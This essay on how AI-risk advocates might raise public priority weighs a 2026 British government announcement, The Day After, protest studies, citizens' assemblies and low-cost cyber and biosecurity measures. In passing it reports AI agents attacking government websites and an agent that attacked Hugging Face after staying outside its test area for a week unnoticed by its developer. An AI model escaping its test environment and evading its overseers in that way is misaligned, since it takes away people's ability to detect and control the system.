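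But Burnham gave other reasons. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) cites his talks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a briefing from the government's own AI Security Institute, and a cyberattack, apparently made possible by AI tools, on the department that pays pensions and benefits. In a letter that Burnham had it publish, the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the letter's writers said they were highly uncertain (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). Experts whom the government employs and can question at any time probably had more influence than a petition. The campaign may still have made it easier for Burnham to speak out by showing him that politicians from several parties would support him.

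Public attention had been growing too. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) credits the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention. News that AI agents had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada added to the pressure. In July, by contrast, the ControlAI campaigner Luciana Berger had been amazed at how far she had to scroll to find news of the attack on Hugging Face (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Burnham's call came after AI had begun causing trouble that voters could see, so it is poor evidence that a government will act on the risk of catastrophe when the public is focused on other things.

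So far the call has produced a new cabinet committee, a promise of draft international standards, and a place at the top of the G20's agenda. Burnham will not host the Manchester summit until November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). The announcement does not legally require AI companies to keep their systems under control. At the Labour Party conference in late September, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law and a shortage of data centers already prevented anyone from building superintelligence in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this argument overstated the law.

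### What *The Day After* changed

Advocates can also campaign to move catastrophe up the public's list of threats. The most famous attempt was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Between 80 and 100 million Americans watched it on November 20, 1983. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organized viewing parties, and supporters of the government's nuclear policy feared the film would turn the country against that policy.

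The film did not have the effect either side expected. For *Before and after The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), researchers telephoned random samples of Americans just before and just after the broadcast. The film did not transform views on armaments or nuclear war, and no new movement followed. The one surprise was that support for President Reagan rose. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) also finds little effect on opinion about a freeze, but notes that as many as 8 in 10 Americans had supported one by 1982. That left little room for a film to increase support.

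Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, looked beyond policy support. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterward. Nuclear war had become more salient, and more people intended to do something to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film. But people also felt less able to make a difference, and fewer expected or even wanted to survive a nuclear war.

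Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak plausibly attribute this to the publicity around the film, but the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and that may also have contributed. Without a group that missed both the publicity and the news, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the film.

The film may have mattered more through one viewer, Reagan, who saw it a month early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits its effects with helping to make the world safer, at a time when Reagan was becoming more conciliatory toward Moscow. But in the same diary entry, quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, Reagan concluded that America had to do everything possible to maintain a deterrent, which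 was already his policy. A year later he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze that most voters said they wanted.

Like the freeze movement, AI campaigners have high support for their policies, but their issue has low salience. A film about AI could help by raising salience, even if it changed nobody's view of regulation. But the fall in people's sense of their own power suggests that frightened viewers who see nothing useful to do may stop thinking about the subject. A campaign should therefore tell viewers which bill to ask about and whom to call.

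### Protest and its radical fringe

Protests can change votes as well as news coverage. Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on April 15, 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, and because rain doesn't depend on local politics, it worked like a random experiment. Where it was dry, more people protested, and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. The rallies drew in people who went on to organize locally, which a film broadcast on one night is less likely to do.

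Movements often argue about whether their most disruptive members help or hurt everyone else. In experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, 2,772 people read about climate or animal rights movements. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as damaging property, because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect. By this account, blocking the doors of an AI company might make testing laws look more moderate, but politely asking for a permanent halt to AI would not.

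Surveys taken around a real protest fit this result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was largest among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The gain was small, and other climate news that week could explain part of it.

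Violence seems to reduce support for a cause. Omar Wasow found that nonviolent Black protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones pushed white voters toward Republicans in 1968. AI protest has been mostly peaceful, but one attack could do more harm than many peaceful protests could undo. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That November, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because it believed that someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI might harm them.

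It is hard to say how much AI campaigns have raised salience so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book became a bestseller in 2025, and public concern rose over the following year, but so did AI's abilities and the number of incidents. Even so, only 1% of voters in Cygnal's poll said AI had driven their vote in the 2026 midterms.

If a salience campaign works, it removes most of the legitimacy constraint and most of the practical one, because the public itself then ranks the danger higher. Such a campaign raises few legitimacy concerns of its own as long as campaigners are honest and peaceful. But it does not remove the evidential constraint. A film can make people fear a small danger as easily as a large one, so once campaigners have pushed AI up the ranking, its new position is even weaker evidence of the size of the risk than the old one was.

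### Citizens' panels on AI

A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group time to think. Organizers choose members by lot, adjust the selection to match the population, and have experts brief them before they make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers also survey participants before and after they deliberate to measure how their opinions change.

Public deliberation has had its clearest effect on policy in Taiwan. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers about online scams, many of which used AI-generated videos of famous people. It chose about 450 volunteers to reflect the population, and they discussed possible rules online in groups of about ten. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required platforms to do so.

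Belgium's panel had a broader subject and less influence. Sixty residents, chosen by lot, met over three weekends in early 2024 and wrote recommendations on how the European Union should approach AI. EU negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, so the panel could affect only later decisions.

Advocates should not assume that informed citizens will end up more worried about AI. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, working for Meta, brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how chatbots should behave. The results, published in 2024, showed that participants generally became more positive about AI after the discussions. However, Meta had chosen the topic, and participants were not discussing catastrophe.

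None of these three panels asked its members to rank AI against other threats. An assembly on AI cannot show that AI deserves priority over health care, because its organizers have already chosen AI as the topic. A better test would repeat the 2012 workshops in which Americans ranked ten national threats, with AI catastrophe added as an eleventh. Members would need to hear from both specialists and skeptics, who could write the summary sheet together so that neither side could later blame the briefing for the result.

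This approach meets the legitimacy constraint better than persuading officials does, because it shows what ordinary people want once they have studied the question. It does not meet it fully, and the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone outside the panel is still asked to defer to people they did not elect, whose views changed for reasons the outsiders have not heard. A government could reduce this problem by publishing the panel's reasons and leaving the decision to the legislature.

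The practical constraint also remains, because other voters' priorities have not changed. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system almost unanimously in 2004. The next year, 58% of voters supported it in a referendum that required 60%, and support fell to 39% in a second vote in 2009. As for the evidential constraint, an informed panel's ranking is better evidence than a poll, but the panel's members would mostly be judging which experts to believe.

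### Measures that serve several threats

Advocates can also accept that voters put living costs first and propose measures that take little money away from easing them. Burnham's announcement contains several. The government's cybersecurity bill would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI and for cyber defenses, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Across Britain's roughly 28 million households, the total is about £25 each. Even pensioners who have never thought about superintelligence have good reason to want the department that pays their pensions to be able to withstand an attack.

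Such measures can appeal to people who disagree about the odds of catastrophe. Suppose a £100 million program prevents £80 million of damage from ordinary cyberattacks. The British government values preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the program would also have to save an expected 10 lives to justify the remaining £20 million. In a country of 69 million people, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 1 in 7 million would be enough. Even a skeptic who puts that chance at 1 in 100,000 would approve if the program removed about 1.4% of the risk. Without the ordinary benefits, it would have to remove about 7%.

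Biosecurity offers similar opportunities. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses or toxins, which would hinder a terrorist as well as an AI system trying to build a weapon. The checks need regular updating. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them, and that updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Testing sewage for new viruses can give early warning of natural pandemics as well as engineered ones.

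Incident reporting is also cheap, but it works only if companies notice the incidents. Ahmed writes that the agent that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realized. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have achieved little during that week, so a reporting rule for AI developers should also require them to monitor their systems.

Of the four approaches, this one does the least damage to legitimacy, provided officials are open about all their purposes. It also largely avoids the practical constraint, because few voters would notice the expense. People can agree to it without first settling what the public's ranking implies about the risk. But all three constraints still apply to anything more expensive. Even in a country with excellent cyber defenses, a company that reports every incident could still train a model that nobody can control.

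Easy measures can also weaken support for harder ones. In experiments that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published in 2019, people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless policy, enrolling households in green energy by default. The default seems to have given them false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Support for the tax recovered when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Advocates for incident reporting should likewise say how much of the danger would remain with it in place.
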